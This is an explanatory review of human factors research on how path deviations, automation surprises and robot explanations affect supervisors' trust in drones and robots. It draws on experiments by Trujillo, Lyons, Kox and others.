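# How automation surprises and path deviations affect operators' trust in autonomous systems

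## Basic concepts of trust, plan deviation and automation surprise

Automation now steers many drones, aircraft, ships and trains along planned routes. A person, called the operator or supervisor in the research literature, monitors the automated system and can intervene, but does not steer it continuously. Since the 1970s, researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have studied how much supervisors trust the automation and whether it deserves that much trust. A departure from the planned route or timetable is relevant to both questions, because the vehicle's movement is one of the few products of the automation that a supervisor can observe.

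Suppose a supervisor is monitoring six survey drones on a map. Each drone follows a route that she approved before take-off, with a scheduled time for each waypoint (a fixed point on the route). Drone 4 then turns left off its route without a command from her, while the other five continue as before. Its compass may have failed, or it may have detected a crane and started to fly around it, as its designers intended. For the moment, her map looks the same in either case, and she has to decide how much to rely on Drone 4 for the next few minutes.

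### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust, in this setting, is the operator's attitude that the drone will help achieve her goal when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. This definition derives from Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review in *Human Factors*. In their account, beliefs about the machine (it held its line all morning) shape the attitude, and the attitude shapes an intention (leave it alone). Reliance is the act that follows if circumstances allow.

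Trust and reliance often differ. A supervisor may distrust Drone 4 but leave it flying because Drone 2 is about to land and needs her attention. She may trust an automatic function but lack the time to switch it on. Her confidence in her own skill also matters. Lee and See cite a study of a car navigation aid in which errors reduced trust in the aid and use of it more among drivers in a familiar city, who were more confident of finding their own way.

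Trust calibration is the match between how far a person trusts a system and how well it performs. Overtrust is more trust than the performance warrants, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is less. Their example of overtrust is the pilots of an Airbus A320 who did not take manual control even as the autopilot flew the aircraft into a crash. Their example of undertrust is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. Earlier, in 1997, Parasuraman and Riley had described misuse, which tends to accompany overtrust, and disuse, which tends to accompany undertrust. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead to monitoring failures. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, and they found that false alarms are a common cause.

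A supervisor can have about the right amount of trust overall but still trust the wrong drones or components. Lee and See therefore also consider how specific trust is. If Drone 4 has a bad compass, the supervisor should trust its navigation less, but not its camera or the five drones with working compasses. People seem able to make such distinctions. In the experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower trust in similar but independent controllers.

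Complacency means checking an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants. The evidence for it comes mostly from people doing several tasks at once. Participants who only had to monitor the automation detected almost all of its failures, whereas those who also had other tasks, and whose automation was highly reliable, were worse at detecting them. Lee and See report the same result with experienced pilots and with infrequent faults. They also give an alternative explanation from the researcher Neville Moray, that rarely checking a machine that rarely fails may be the best use of limited attention, even if some failures are missed. A missed deviation proves complacency only if the supervisor should have looked sooner. If she gives each of six drones ten seconds in every minute, Drone 4 can be off its line for fifty seconds before she looks at it again, even though she has not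 been complacent.

### What trust rests on

Lee and See divide the information that supports trust into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does and has done, including its reliability, predictability and ability to achieve the supervisor's goals. Process is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation and make sense to the supervisor. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the supervisor is using it as they intended. For Drone 4, the performance might be forty earlier flights close to the planned path, the process a route planner that steers around obstacles, and the purpose surveying building sites in light wind. In a gale, the supervisor would have less reason to trust the drone, however good its record, because she would be using it outside its intended purpose.

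People's trust in an automated system's performance, process and purpose can respond differently to the same change. In a simulated pasteurisation plant that Lee and See describe, participants rated their trust in each separately. Changes in how well the plant ran affected the performance ratings most, while the presence or absence of a fault had its largest effect on the process ratings. Trust can also form without a record of good work, as in another study where operators who first read a description of what the automation was for trusted its purpose highly before they had seen much of its performance.

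People also infer one ground for trust from another. A supervisor who has watched a drone keep to its line on forty flights may infer that its software simply follows the line, which is wrong if the software also avoids obstacles. Lee and See expect trust to suffer when observation contradicts what a person has inferred, and they report that trust based on several grounds tends to be steadier than trust based on one. A supervisor who trusts Drone 4 only because it has always kept to its line therefore loses her only reason for trust when it turns, while a colleague who knows about the route planner has another explanation available.

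### Deviations from a plan

A four-dimensional plan specifies the latitude, longitude and altitude at which a vehicle should be, and when. A path deviation is a difference between where the vehicle is, or is heading, and where it should be under the plan. A schedule deviation is a difference between the planned time of an event, such as reaching a waypoint, and its actual or predicted time.

Suppose the plan has Drone 4 leave waypoint A at 10:00:00 and fly 1,200 metres due east to waypoint B at a steady 10 metres per second, arriving at 10:02:00. At 10:01:00 it should be 600 metres along the line, but it is 500 metres along and 30 metres north. The sideways distance from the planned line, here 30 metres, is the cross-track error. The drone is also 100 metres behind, and if it now flies straight to B at its planned speed, it will arrive about ten seconds late.

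Whether either figure counts as a departure from the plan depends on the tolerance, which is the largest deviation the plan allows. Wind and sensor error cause small deviations in every flight, so without a tolerance every flight would count as a departure. If the plan allows 20 metres to each side and 15 seconds at each waypoint, Drone 4 is 10 metres outside the side limit but still on schedule. If the side limit were 40 metres, the same flight would be entirely on plan.

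The words "or is heading" in the definition cover deviations that can't be detected from current position alone. For example, a drone exactly on its line but flying five degrees away from it at 10 metres per second has no cross-track error yet. It is moving sideways at about 0.9 metres per second, so it will pass the 20-metre limit in about 23 seconds.

### Modes and automation surprise

A mode is a setting of the automation that determines which targets it pursues and how it responds to commands. Drone 4 might have separate modes for following its route, avoiding obstacles and flying home. A command to speed up could work in the route mode but have no effect in the avoidance mode. Mode confusion is a false belief about which mode the automation is in or what that mode will do. The supervisor's beliefs come from her mental model, which is her working idea of how the system behaves. If that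 model doesn't include an avoidance mode, she has no way to expect the turn.

An automation surprise occurs when an operator discovers that the automation is doing something unexpected, or not doing something expected. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, a report to NASA on cockpit automation, give "What is it doing now?" as a surprised pilot's typical question. They trace the surprise to an earlier gap between what the crew thinks the automation will do and what it has been set up to do. This gap can result from a pilot's mistaken entry or from what they call an indirect mode change, in which the automation changes its own status based on its internal logic, its interpretation of earlier inputs and the conditions its sensors detect.

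Woods and Sarter hold that surprise is most likely when the automated system acts on its own without an immediately preceding command, the user's mental model of how it works in different situations has gaps, and feedback about what it is doing and will do next is weak. All three conditions are met for the supervisor of Drone 4 if the drone switches to avoidance by itself, nobody has taught her that it can, and the map shows only a moving dot. Better feedback would increase transparency, which is the degree to which a system shows what it is doing, why, and what it expects to happen next. Later researchers have divided transparency into levels. Woods and Sarter based the three conditions on conversations with pilots and instructors, surveys, incident reports and simulator studies of airline crews. They note that most of the breakdowns they found in everyday flying had no significant consequences.

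Woods and Sarter observe that crews generally discover they have misunderstood the automation from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from displays of the automation's state. The aircraft may stay level past the point where its descent should begin, or climb or descend through its target altitude without levelling off. Both are vertical path deviations. Surprise is tied to deviation because the deviation is often the first sign of a misunderstanding that began minutes earlier. Woods and Sarter warn that by the time the aircraft's behaviour reveals the misunderstanding, too little time may remain to recover.

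Still, a deviation and a surprise can occur separately. If the supervisor had received a message about the crane before the turn, Drone 4's departure from its line would not have surprised her. If she had expected it to go round the crane and it had flown straight on, she would have been surprised even though it followed the plan.

### Four situations

A deviation on the map suggests that the drone may have a fault, but it is not conclusive, because either can occur without the other. Faults and deviations can each be present or absent, which gives four situations, and well-calibrated trust would change differently across them.

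| Situation | Example | What well-calibrated trust does |
|---|---|---|
| A fault causes a deviation | The compass fails and Drone 4 drifts left | Falls, for Drone 4 and for any drone likely to share the defect; recovers after a repair that works |
| The deviation is a sound change of plan | Drone 4 goes round a crane and rejoins its line | Holds steady, while the supervisor revises what she expects |
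| A fault produces no visible deviation | The position sensor is wrong, so the map draws Drone 4 on its line while it flies 40 metres to the side | Falls, but only a check against some other source can give her the reason |
| Normal operation | Drone 4 is on its line and on time, with its sensors working | Stays where the drone's record puts it |

The supervisor's map shows whether each drone appears to be on its planned path, but to calibrate her trust she needs to know whether the drone has a fault. On the map, a drone with a failed compass can look just like one taking a detour, and a drone with a bad position sensor can look just like one flying normally.

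Trust takes time to adjust after a fault. Lee and See describe an analysis in which a fault has its largest effect on trust at once and a residual effect that fades exponentially, roughly as e<sup>−t/τ</sup>, where t is the time since the fault and τ is a constant for how quickly the person's trust adjusts. The resulting equation accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in operators' reliance. Trust falls and then recovers after a temporary failure, but if the failure persists, trust keeps falling until operators understand the fault and learn to work around it. A small fault with unpredictable results lowered trust more than a large but constant error. On that evidence, a drone that always flies 15 metres to the left might keep more of its supervisor's trust than one that wanders unpredictably by five metres.

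The risk with a sound change of plan is that trust falls when it should not. Lee and See state that a discrepancy between what operators expect and what the automation does can undermine trust even when the automation performs well. To be sound, however, a change must serve the supervisor's goals, not merely keep the drone safe. If a detour saves Drone 4 from the crane but puts it in the path of Drone 5, the change of plan is poor, and some loss of trust in the route planner would be justified.

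The hidden fault is harder to notice because nothing on the map prompts her to look. Her trust may even rise, since people tend to monitor highly trusted automation less often, and Lee and See point out that trust can then keep growing despite occasional faults. Normal operation poses a milder form of the same danger if uneventful flights gradually lead the supervisor to check less than the drone's reliability warrants.

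### How researchers measure trust

Researchers cannot observe trust directly, so they infer it. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, sort the methods into self-report, behaviour and physiological signals such as brain activity. Questionnaires are the most common method and can cover ability, reliability and intent in some detail. However, trust changes during a task, and Kohn and colleagues consider infrequent rating scales poorly suited to recording those changes. A questionnaire at the end of the supervisor's shift would combine Drone 4's turn, her alarm and the drone's safe return into one answer.

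Repeated ratings track changes in trust better than a single rating. De Visser, Beatty and colleagues (2018), in *Learning From the Slips of Others*, had participants watch four algorithms judge which way an arrow pointed, and asked for a trust rating from 0 to 9 after every block of 160 trials. However, repeated ratings interrupt the task, and de Visser and colleagues note that merely reflecting on how much one trusts an agent can change one's view of it.

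Behavioural measures of trust don't require questioning the supervisor. An experimenter can count how often she intervenes, for example by taking manual control, or record how she checks the system, for example how often and how long she looks at each drone. But *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* notes that there may be no behaviour to observe when a person does not interact with the system. This weakness matters especially for supervisors. Eye tracking provides some data in these cases, but it doesn't show whether a glance came from doubt or habit.

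These measures can disagree because a questionnaire measures an attitude, while an intervention also depends on workload, risk and self-confidence. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* observes that some questionnaires also include questions about intentions. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, cite people who reported high trust but then chose manual control, and others who reported low trust but kept using poor automation, particularly when they were busy. A scale designed to identify complacent people can also mislead. Lee and See report an experiment in which participants who scored high on such a scale detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, while the others detected 18.7%.

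Suppose the supervisor does not intervene for two minutes after Drone 4 turns. Her intervention count is zero whether or not she trusts the drone. If she rates her trust in it at 3 out of 9 and looks at it every few seconds, she probably distrusts it but is too busy to take over. If she rates her trust at 8 and never looks at the drone, she may not have seen the turn.

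## Drone arrivals at NASA Langley and the size of the deviation

In *Operator Trust Function for Predicted Drone Arrival*, Anna Trujillo at NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia tried to express a supervisor's trust as an equation that included the size of the path deviation. In her experiment, which NASA funded in 2016, participants watched a simulated drone fly towards a gate and rated their confidence that it would get there. The gate was a waypoint with an arrival time, so the drone could miss it by being in the wrong place or by arriving at the wrong time.

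Trujillo was interested in vehicles that replan their own routes around weather or other aircraft. Such a vehicle can behave in too many ways for anyone to check them all in advance. She proposed establishing limits on how far the vehicle can stray and showing them to the operator. To test this, she needed a drone whose next movement participants couldn't predict but whose largest possible deviation she knew.

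### Deviations from a chaotic circuit

She generated the deviations with a model of Chua's circuit, a small electronic circuit with two capacitors, an inductor, a resistor and a component called the Chua diode, whose current does not rise in proportion to the voltage. In its standard form, three equations describe the circuit:

C<sub>1</sub> dv<sub>1</sub>/dt = (v<sub>2</sub> − v<sub>1</sub>)/R − f(v<sub>1</sub>)

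C<sub>2</sub> dv<sub>2</sub>/dt = (v<sub>1</sub> − v<sub>2</sub>)/R + i

L di/dt = −v<sub>2</sub>

Here v<sub>1</sub> and v<sub>2</sub> are the voltages across the capacitors C<sub>1</sub> and C<sub>2</sub>, i is the current through the inductor L, R is the resistance, and f(v<sub>1</sub>) is the current through the diode. With suitable components, the circuit is chaotic. The voltages swing back and forth without repeating, and a tiny difference in their starting values soon leads to a very different sequence, but mathematicians can prove that the voltages stay within a certain range. The circuit contains no randomness, so a drone that follows it is unpredictable only to someone who doesn't know the equations.

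Trujillo used the circuit's signals as the drone's errors in latitude, longitude, altitude and time. Each run of the circuit produces only three signals, so she ran it twice, with the same capacitors but a different resistance. She applied the errors to four kinds of path: a level straight line, a straight climb or descent, a back-and-forth sweep with changing altitude, and a rising or falling helix. She used three levels of error, plus a scenario called Exceed in which the drone finished outside its bounds. Position errors are in normalised units, which Trujillo does not convert to metres.

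| Level | Largest position error (units) | Largest time error (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 5 |
| Medium | 12 | 7 |
| High | 14 | 9 |
| Exceed | 14 in latitude and altitude, 16 in longitude | 7 |

The drone's deviations had no underlying cause for participants to discover, such as a broken compass or a crane to avoid. The experiment therefore tests how people respond to the size of a deviation, but it cannot show whether they distinguish a fault from a sensible change of plan.

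### Five displays and three ratings

Each participant saw five displays. Every display after the first kept what the previous one showed and added one item:

1. The drone's current position against its prescribed path.
2. A panel with the drone's predicted error at the gate in latitude, longitude, altitude and time, each drawn as a dot. A green area marked acceptable errors, up to 10 units in position and 5 seconds in time, and the areas beyond it were red.
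3. Bars for the range of possible errors around each prediction.
4. The predicted error and the two ends of its range in figures.
5. The likelihood of each of those values, as a percentage.

The predictions used the average rate of change over the last five seconds. Suppose that, 20 seconds into a run, the drone is 4 units too far north and this error has been growing by 0.7 units a second. At that rate, the drone will be 11 units off when it reaches the gate 10 seconds later. A panel that simply projected the rate forward would show a red dot, even though the drone is still well inside the limit.

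Participants watched 15 runs of 30 seconds, three with each display, and had two practice runs whenever the display changed. The simulation paused at 10 seconds, at 20 seconds and at the end of each run. At each pause, participants answered "How confident are you that the drone would reach its gate?" on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 meant absolute certainty that it would arrive within the prescribed limits. A full session produced 45 of these ratings. After each run, participants filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire.

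### The regression equation

Trujillo then used linear regression to find which factors best predicted the last of the three ratings. Her equation has this form:

C<sub>end</sub> = 36 + 0.24 C<sub>20</sub> + 0.21 C<sub>10</sub> + P + D + R

C<sub>20</sub> and C<sub>10</sub> are the ratings at 20 and 10 seconds. P is 15 for participants with low frustration and good performance, 9 for those in the middle, and 0 for those with high frustration and poor performance. Trujillo writes that large deviations decreased the final rating by nine, so D, the path deviation term, is −9 for large deviations and 0 for smaller ones. R is 6 for runs at the beginning or end of the session and 0 for those in the middle. She suggests this pattern may come from a lapse of attention halfway through.

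A participant with low frustration might give ratings of 60 at 10 seconds and 70 at 20 seconds in a middle run. These ratings contribute 0.21 × 60 = 12.6 and 0.24 × 70 = 16.8 points to the predicted final rating. Adding the constant of 36 and the participant's 15 points gives a prediction of about 80 if the deviation is low or medium, and about 71 if it is large. The gap between the predictions is more certain than their level, because they become 89 and 80 if the equation adds nine points for low and medium deviations instead of subtracting nine for large ones.

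The full effect of a large deviation is probably more than nine points. Participants had been watching the drone wander since the start of the run, which may already have lowered their first two ratings. The nine points are the further drop after controlling for those ratings. If a large deviation had also lowered each of those two ratings by nine points, the final rating would be about 13 points lower in total.

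### How well the equation holds up

The equation accounts for about 60% of the variation in the final ratings. That is a good fit for data on people's judgements, but it comes from only nine participants, and Trujillo calls the results preliminary. The most important factor was what she calls subject personality, with an importance of 0.30 against 0.24 for path deviation. She sorted the nine people into three groups using the same data she used to fit the equation, not a separate personality test, and then described the groups by their frustration and performance. To predict a tenth person's rating, a researcher would first have to work out which group that person belonged to.

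In Trujillo's table of prediction errors, the average error is between 5.5 and 10.4 points for eight of the nine participants and 24.6 for the ninth. The average across all nine is about 10 points, which she considers fairly accurate, but this is slightly more than the nine points that separate a large deviation from a small one. The equation can therefore describe a tendency over many runs, but its likely error for a single run is as large as the effect of deviation size. Its errors would probably be larger for new participants, because Trujillo calculated these on the same runs she used to fit the equation.

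Only the largest deviations lowered confidence. This is surprising because the medium level could also take the drone outside the green area, by up to 2 units in position and 2 seconds in time. Participants may have cared more about how far the drone went past the limit than about whether it crossed it. But a chaotic signal reaches its extremes only occasionally, so the dots in a medium run may have stayed green most of the time. Trujillo does not report how long each run spent in the red, and with so few participants the regression could easily have missed a drop of two or three points. The result is weak evidence that people forgive small breaches of a tolerance, and it gives designers little basis for setting one.

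The type of display had no separate effect either. Trujillo suggests that the richer displays worked by making deviations easier to see, so their influence appeared in the regression as an effect of deviation. Or there may have been too few runs to detect a difference, since nine people with three runs each give only 27 runs per display. Her experiment therefore does not show that predictions, ranges and percentages are useless to a supervisor.

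The pauses may also have shaped the ratings. In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task*, Dekarske, Bales and colleagues (2024) let 65 people move a trust slider whenever they liked while a simulated robot arm stowed blocks on a space station. The robot used one of two named algorithms, one that placed every block correctly and one that misplaced half of them. When people gave ratings depended mainly on how far the robot was through its task, and much less on how well it was doing or how much they trusted it. Participants asked for a rating 10 seconds into a 30-second flight may not yet have formed a view they would have offered unprompted.

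### A forecast or a measure of trust

Trujillo treats confidence in the drone's arrival as a measure of trust, but she asks participants for a forecast. A drone that strays far from its path is more likely to miss its gate, so low confidence may be accurate. If drones with large deviations arrived within the limits in seven runs out of ten, a rating of 71 would be almost perfectly calibrated and a rating of 80 would be too high. Telling accurate pessimism from undertrust would require comparing the ratings with how often the drones arrived, but Trujillo compares them only with the equation's predictions. The last rating is also an odd forecast, because the drone was due at the gate when the run ended, so hardly any flight remained to predict.

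A supervisor may also expect a drone to arrive late because of a gale and still trust it if she believes its navigation is sound. Or she may distrust a drone that she is sure will arrive, because its last turn made no sense to her. The usual definition of trust requires that the person has something to lose, but Trujillo's participants had nothing of their own at stake in the arrival.

Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, distinguished people's forecasts of a robot's performance from their trust in it, and added a small stake to the forecasts. Their 326 participants watched videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in a bin. Before each video, they bet $2 of their pay on either the robot or a coin toss, and rated their confidence in the bet from 1 to 5. The researchers counted confidence in the robot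 as positive and confidence in the coin as negative. They call the resulting score, which runs from −5 to +5, perceived reliability, and describe it as correlated with trustworthiness.

The kind of failure seemed to matter. The average score fell by 3.40 points when the arm pushed the bottle about without gripping it, and by 2.46 when the arm froze on its way to the bottle. It fell by only 0.67 when the arm smoothly put a stapler in the bin instead. When the arm threw away a reusable thermos, the score did not fall at all, and 42% of those viewers thought the robot had succeeded. However, the evidence for a difference between the kinds of failure is weak, and it missed the threshold Violette and colleagues had set after they corrected for multiple tests. If the pattern holds for vehicles, a drone that wobbles around the right line, as all of Trujillo's did, could reduce its operator's confidence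 more than one that flies smoothly to the wrong gate, although flying to the wrong gate may be the more serious error.

### How trust carries over from one moment to the next

In Trujillo's equation, a 10-point change in the rating at 20 seconds changes the final rating by only 2.4 points. This weak carry-over makes sense for a forecast, because operators can mostly disregard the drone's earlier positions once they see its latest one. The equation has no term for the previous run, so it cannot show whether a bad flight lowers confidence in the next one.

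Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured this kind of carry-over directly, though with a computer aid instead of a vehicle. Seventy-five people memorised pictures and then had 40 attempts at picking the familiar picture from a pair. Each time they chose alone, saw a recommendation from an automated aid, made a final choice and learned whether it was correct. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the participant's group. The change in trust from one attempt to the next depended on what had just happened:

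| Person's first choice | Aid's recommendation | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Every kind of failure changed trust more than any kind of success, and by these averages one failure offset roughly three successes. A correct recommendation raised trust more when participants had first chosen wrongly, perhaps because they had learned something from the aid. An error lowered trust more when the final choice was also wrong. This is an instance of outcome bias, which also affects how people judge robots that leave their path.

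If trust rises by about 1.5 points after each success and falls by about 4.3 after each failure, it stays level when the aid fails about one time in four. It should therefore drift down at 70% reliability and up at 80% or 90%. The ratings after the last attempt roughly fit this, at 56.6, 73.8 and 81.6 for the three groups. Yang and colleagues found that reliability had no significant effect on the size of each change. They conclude that a less reliable aid ends up less trusted because its failures add up.

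A perfectly rational observer would show the same asymmetry, so it need not be a bias. Suppose a drone has reached its gate in 8 flights out of 10, and its supervisor takes 80% as her estimate of its reliability. Another success makes it 9 out of 11, or 82%, while a failure makes it 8 out of 11, or 73%. The failure moves her estimate four times as far because failures are rarer and so carry more information. For a drone that had succeeded in 9 flights out of 10, the ratio would be nine to one. By this standard, the three-to-one ratio in Yang and colleagues' data is not excessive. People did not seem to react more strongly to the errors of a more reliable aid, which looks less rational, but comparing three groups of about 25 people is a weak test of that.

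The same arithmetic helps to explain why people in the betting experiment recovered so quickly. After the first video, Violette and colleagues showed every participant two more in which the robot succeeded. By the end, average scores in every group were above where they had started, and 95% of participants bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3 out of 5. Those who had seen a failure without an immediate recovery still scored lower, at 3.88 against 4.58 for the rest. Participants had placed their first bet before watching any video, so they had no long record to weigh against the failure. Someone who starts at even odds, as if she had already seen one success and one failure, lowers her estimate of the robot's chance of success to 1 in 3 after a failure and raises it to 3 in 5 after two successes. Three straight successes would have brought it to 4 in 5. A few more good flights will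 repair less of the damage for a supervisor who had watched forty good flights before the failure.

Physical failures can change trust more than a wrong picture does. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) followed 30 people through two construction tasks with a robot that first succeeded and then failed. On a scale from 0 to 100, average trust fell by 19.5 points after the failure in the first task and by 20.1 in the second. An apology with a sad face on the robot's screen restored 44% of the loss in the first task and 38% in the second. Part of each fall only reversed a recent gain, because the success just before the failure had raised trust well above its starting level.

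### Differences between supervisors

Averages can hide people who react in opposite ways. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, studied 51 people who supervised a simulated swarm of robots looking for 30 survivors in a square 50 kilometres wide. The supervisors could spread the swarm out to search faster, or draw it together to detect survivors more reliably. They reported rises and falls in their trust in steps of 5%, and the simulation paused if they had reported nothing for 45 seconds. Williams and colleagues then fitted a model of this form:

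T<sub>next</sub> = A T<sub>now</sub> + B × performance + G

T is trust and G is a constant. Performance is the recent rate of finding survivors relative to a benchmark based on the rate since the start, so it can be positive or negative. A determines how much of the present trust carries over, and B determines how strongly performance changes it. A, B and G each take one value when the recent rate is below the benchmark and another when it is at or above it, so poor performance can affect trust differently from good performance.

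The largest group, 59% of participants, had almost the same carry-over in both conditions, with A at 0.998 and 0.997. A third of participants lost trust quickly and regained it slowly. The remaining 8%, about four people, gained trust quickly and lost it slowly. The largest group was still not fully symmetrical, because its B was 24.2 when performance was poor and 8.9 when it was good. This ratio of 2.7 is close to the one in Yang and colleagues' experiment, but the two studies measured performance so differently that the match may be a coincidence.

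The group that lost trust quickly is harder to interpret. Williams and colleagues sorted people by A alone, and the fitted values of B for this group are negative, which would mean that better searching made these supervisors trust the swarm slightly less. It seems more likely that their trust changed for reasons the model does not include. Still, models fitted separately to the three groups had smaller worst-case errors on new sessions than one model fitted to everyone. A display that adapted to the supervisor's trust would therefore probably need the type of supervisor as an input, much as Trujillo's equation requires a participant's group.

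Carry-over also appears in models of vehicles that travel together. *Human-Machine Bidirectional Trust-Aware Analysis and Design for Human-Led Truck Platooning* (2026) models trust in both directions between a human driver who leads a convoy and the automated truck behind. In its example of disturbed driving, trust falls, then returns towards its earlier high level once normal driving resumes. The model's equations assume this inertia, so the recovery is not further evidence for it.

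### Deviations measured in metres

Trujillo's normalised units make it hard to say how far a real drone can stray before people mind. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Lowell have designed a test that would measure deviations in metres. Their general method, described in the *DECISIVE Test Methods Handbook* (2022), is to film small drones carrying out scripted tasks, show people the videos, and survey their trust in the drone. Filming takes time and money, and crashing a drone on cue can be dangerous, so *Validating Drone Trust Testing in Navigation Deviation Cases in Simulation* (2023) proposes replacing some of the filmed flights with simulated ones. The group had earlier found that simulated collisions and losses of communication produced the same trust results as real ones.

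The proposed test has four grades: no deviation, a deviation of less than 0.25 metres, a deviation of more than 0.25 metres, and a collision. It would use direct questions about trust, which would avoid confusing trust with a forecast. It could also show whether trust falls steadily with distance or, as seems possible from Trujillo's data, only after a large deviation. But a single boundary between small and large deviations can't locate the point where trust begins to fall, and the collision grade mixes the effect of damage with that of deviation. A drone could pass half a metre off its line in an open field without harm, while a smaller error in a narrow tunnel could cause a crash.

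The 2023 paper is a proposal without results. *The Role of Drone Appearance and Capability in Human Trust* (Rezaei Khavas, Majdi and colleagues, 2025), a later study from the same university, used the video method with 180 people but varied the drone's appearance and capability instead. In one comparison, participants watched either a caged drone with lights or an uncaged drone without them map a dark corridor. The drone with lights, which recorded clearer pictures, scored 45.1 on a standard trust questionnaire, against 41.1 for the other. In a bright corridor, where both drones recorded equally good pictures, trust in them did not differ significantly.

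Rezaei Khavas and colleagues chose recorded video partly because a drone programmed to follow a set path still flies it slightly differently each time. In a filmed test of quarter-metre deviations, that variation would have to stay well below 0.25 metres, or some flights labelled as having no deviation would belong in the next grade.

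## Robots that leave the planned path, with and without an explanation

The drones in Trujillo's experiment strayed for no reason that a participant could have discovered. When a robot turns off its route because rubble blocks the way, it can report that reason to the supervisor if its designers have programmed it to. Several research groups have tested how such a report affects trust. Typically they lead participants to expect one course of action, make the robot take another, and vary what the participants hear about the change.

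### A search robot off its planned path

Research on repairing trust in robots had concentrated on apologies, but a robot that leaves its planned path may not have made an error to apologize for. Lyons, Hamdan and Vo (2023), in *Explanations and trust*, therefore tested explanations instead. They showed 148 people online videos of a robot on an urban search-and-rescue task. The robot followed its planned path in one search and deviated from it in the next. The human and the robot had a debriefing after each search, and the one after the deviation took one of four forms.

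Participants trusted the robot less after the deviation. They also gave lower ratings to its ability (competence at its task), benevolence (commitment to the person's interests) and integrity (adherence to principles the person accepts, such as honesty). Researchers often divide trustworthiness into these three qualities, which correspond roughly to Lee and See's performance, purpose and process. Ability ratings understandably fell, since a robot off its path may have lost its way. The lower ratings for benevolence and integrity are more surprising, because a change of route is little evidence of a robot's purpose or honesty. People may have taken the deviation as a breach of an agreement.

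Participants also shifted responsibility for events from the human to the robot. This makes sense if people attribute a result to whoever chose the route, which is the person who approved the plan until the robot picks its own path. The shift could be risky because a supervisor who regards the result as the robot's responsibility may intervene less readily, even though she still can.

The explanations that best limited the fall in trust gave a reason for the deviation and highlighted the robot's awareness of its surroundings. They probably worked by changing what operators inferred from the deviation. An unexplained turn off the path may mean that a sensor has failed, but if the robot reports a collapsed corridor ahead, the same turn suggests that its sensors are working.

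*When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) summarises a navigation experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot deviated from a person's directive. Some participants received no explanation, while others received one that cited a cause outside the robot, a lack of ability or a lack of integrity. Citing an outside cause repaired trust best, and citing a lack of integrity repaired it least.

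The amount of detail may matter too. *REX* (2024) tested explanations from robots that changed a requested action because it conflicted with something else, such as a rule. When the explanation named only the type of conflict, 45.8% of responses indicated that it was not enough to fully accept the robot's action. One participant wanted to know which rules the request had broken. When the explanation described the conflict and the reasoning behind the new action, 61% of participants indicated that it gave them essential background. The first figure counts responses and the second counts participants, so they can't be compared directly to measure the benefit of detail. Both figures also reflect opinions of the explanations rather than trust in the robot.

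### The turn towards the riverbed

Lyons and colleagues' participants only watched the robot on video. In *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024), 82 participants, most of them university students, each went on a virtual military mission with a four-legged robot. The robot led the way to a place where a helicopter would drop supplies at a fixed time, and the mission would fail if the pair arrived late. The participant stayed close to the robot for protection and counted red and blue barrels that stood for possible bombs.

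Participants saw a map and a video of the planned route. The researchers told them to follow this plan strictly because the team had coordinated it with the helicopter pilot. In a training mission, the robot kept to the plan and crossed the river by a bridge. In the next mission, presented as the real one, it turned off the planned route before the river came into view and headed for a stretch where the riverbed had supposedly dried up.

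Half the participants heard updates in a synthetic voice throughout both missions. At the turn, they heard that the robot had detected a faster route because the river had dried up. The other half heard nothing in either mission. When the pair reached the riverbed, half of each group read on the screen that they had crossed safely and arrived two minutes early. The rest read that the riverbed had not dried fully, that quicksand had made it impossible to cross, and that they had missed the helicopter. This two-by-two design (explanation or silence, success or failure) produced four groups of 20 or 21 people.

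Participants rated the robot's trustworthiness four times during the second mission, on an 11-item questionnaire with a scale from 1 to 7. The mean across all four groups was 5.1 before the turn, 4.6 after it, 4.6 just before the outcome and 4.5 at the end. The main result is that ratings stayed stable at the turn among participants who heard the explanation. Nearly all of the fall must therefore have come from the half who heard no explanation, whose ratings must have dropped by between 0.8 and 1 point. Just after the turn, the robot that explained itself scored 1.2 points higher than the silent one. The gap narrowed to 1.0 before the outcome and 0.8 after it.

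Listening to the explanations did not seem to take participants much effort. Their workload ratings and the accuracy of their barrel counts did not differ significantly from those of the groups that heard no explanation. But they heard only a few short messages from one robot, so the result does not show that a supervisor could absorb explanations from six drones.

Participants did not all agree that the robot had left the plan. When they rated how closely it had followed the plan, the average was 6.3 out of 7 after the training mission and 3.8 after the second mission. The second set of ratings had a standard deviation of 2.0, so many people must have answered above the midpoint even though the robot had plainly taken another route. Some may have thought the plan was to reach the helicopter in time, not to cross the bridge.

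The experiment does not separate the effect of the reason from the effect of the voice, because only one robot spoke. Kox and colleagues reply that the voice alone made no difference in the training mission, when the updates only described the robot's movements. They suggest that participants did not need updates there because they had already seen the whole route on video. This is a fair argument, but a voice might matter only when something unexpected happens. A third group that heard "right turn" without a reason would have settled the question. Lyons and colleagues compared different explanations, and their results give some independent support to the view that the reason matters.

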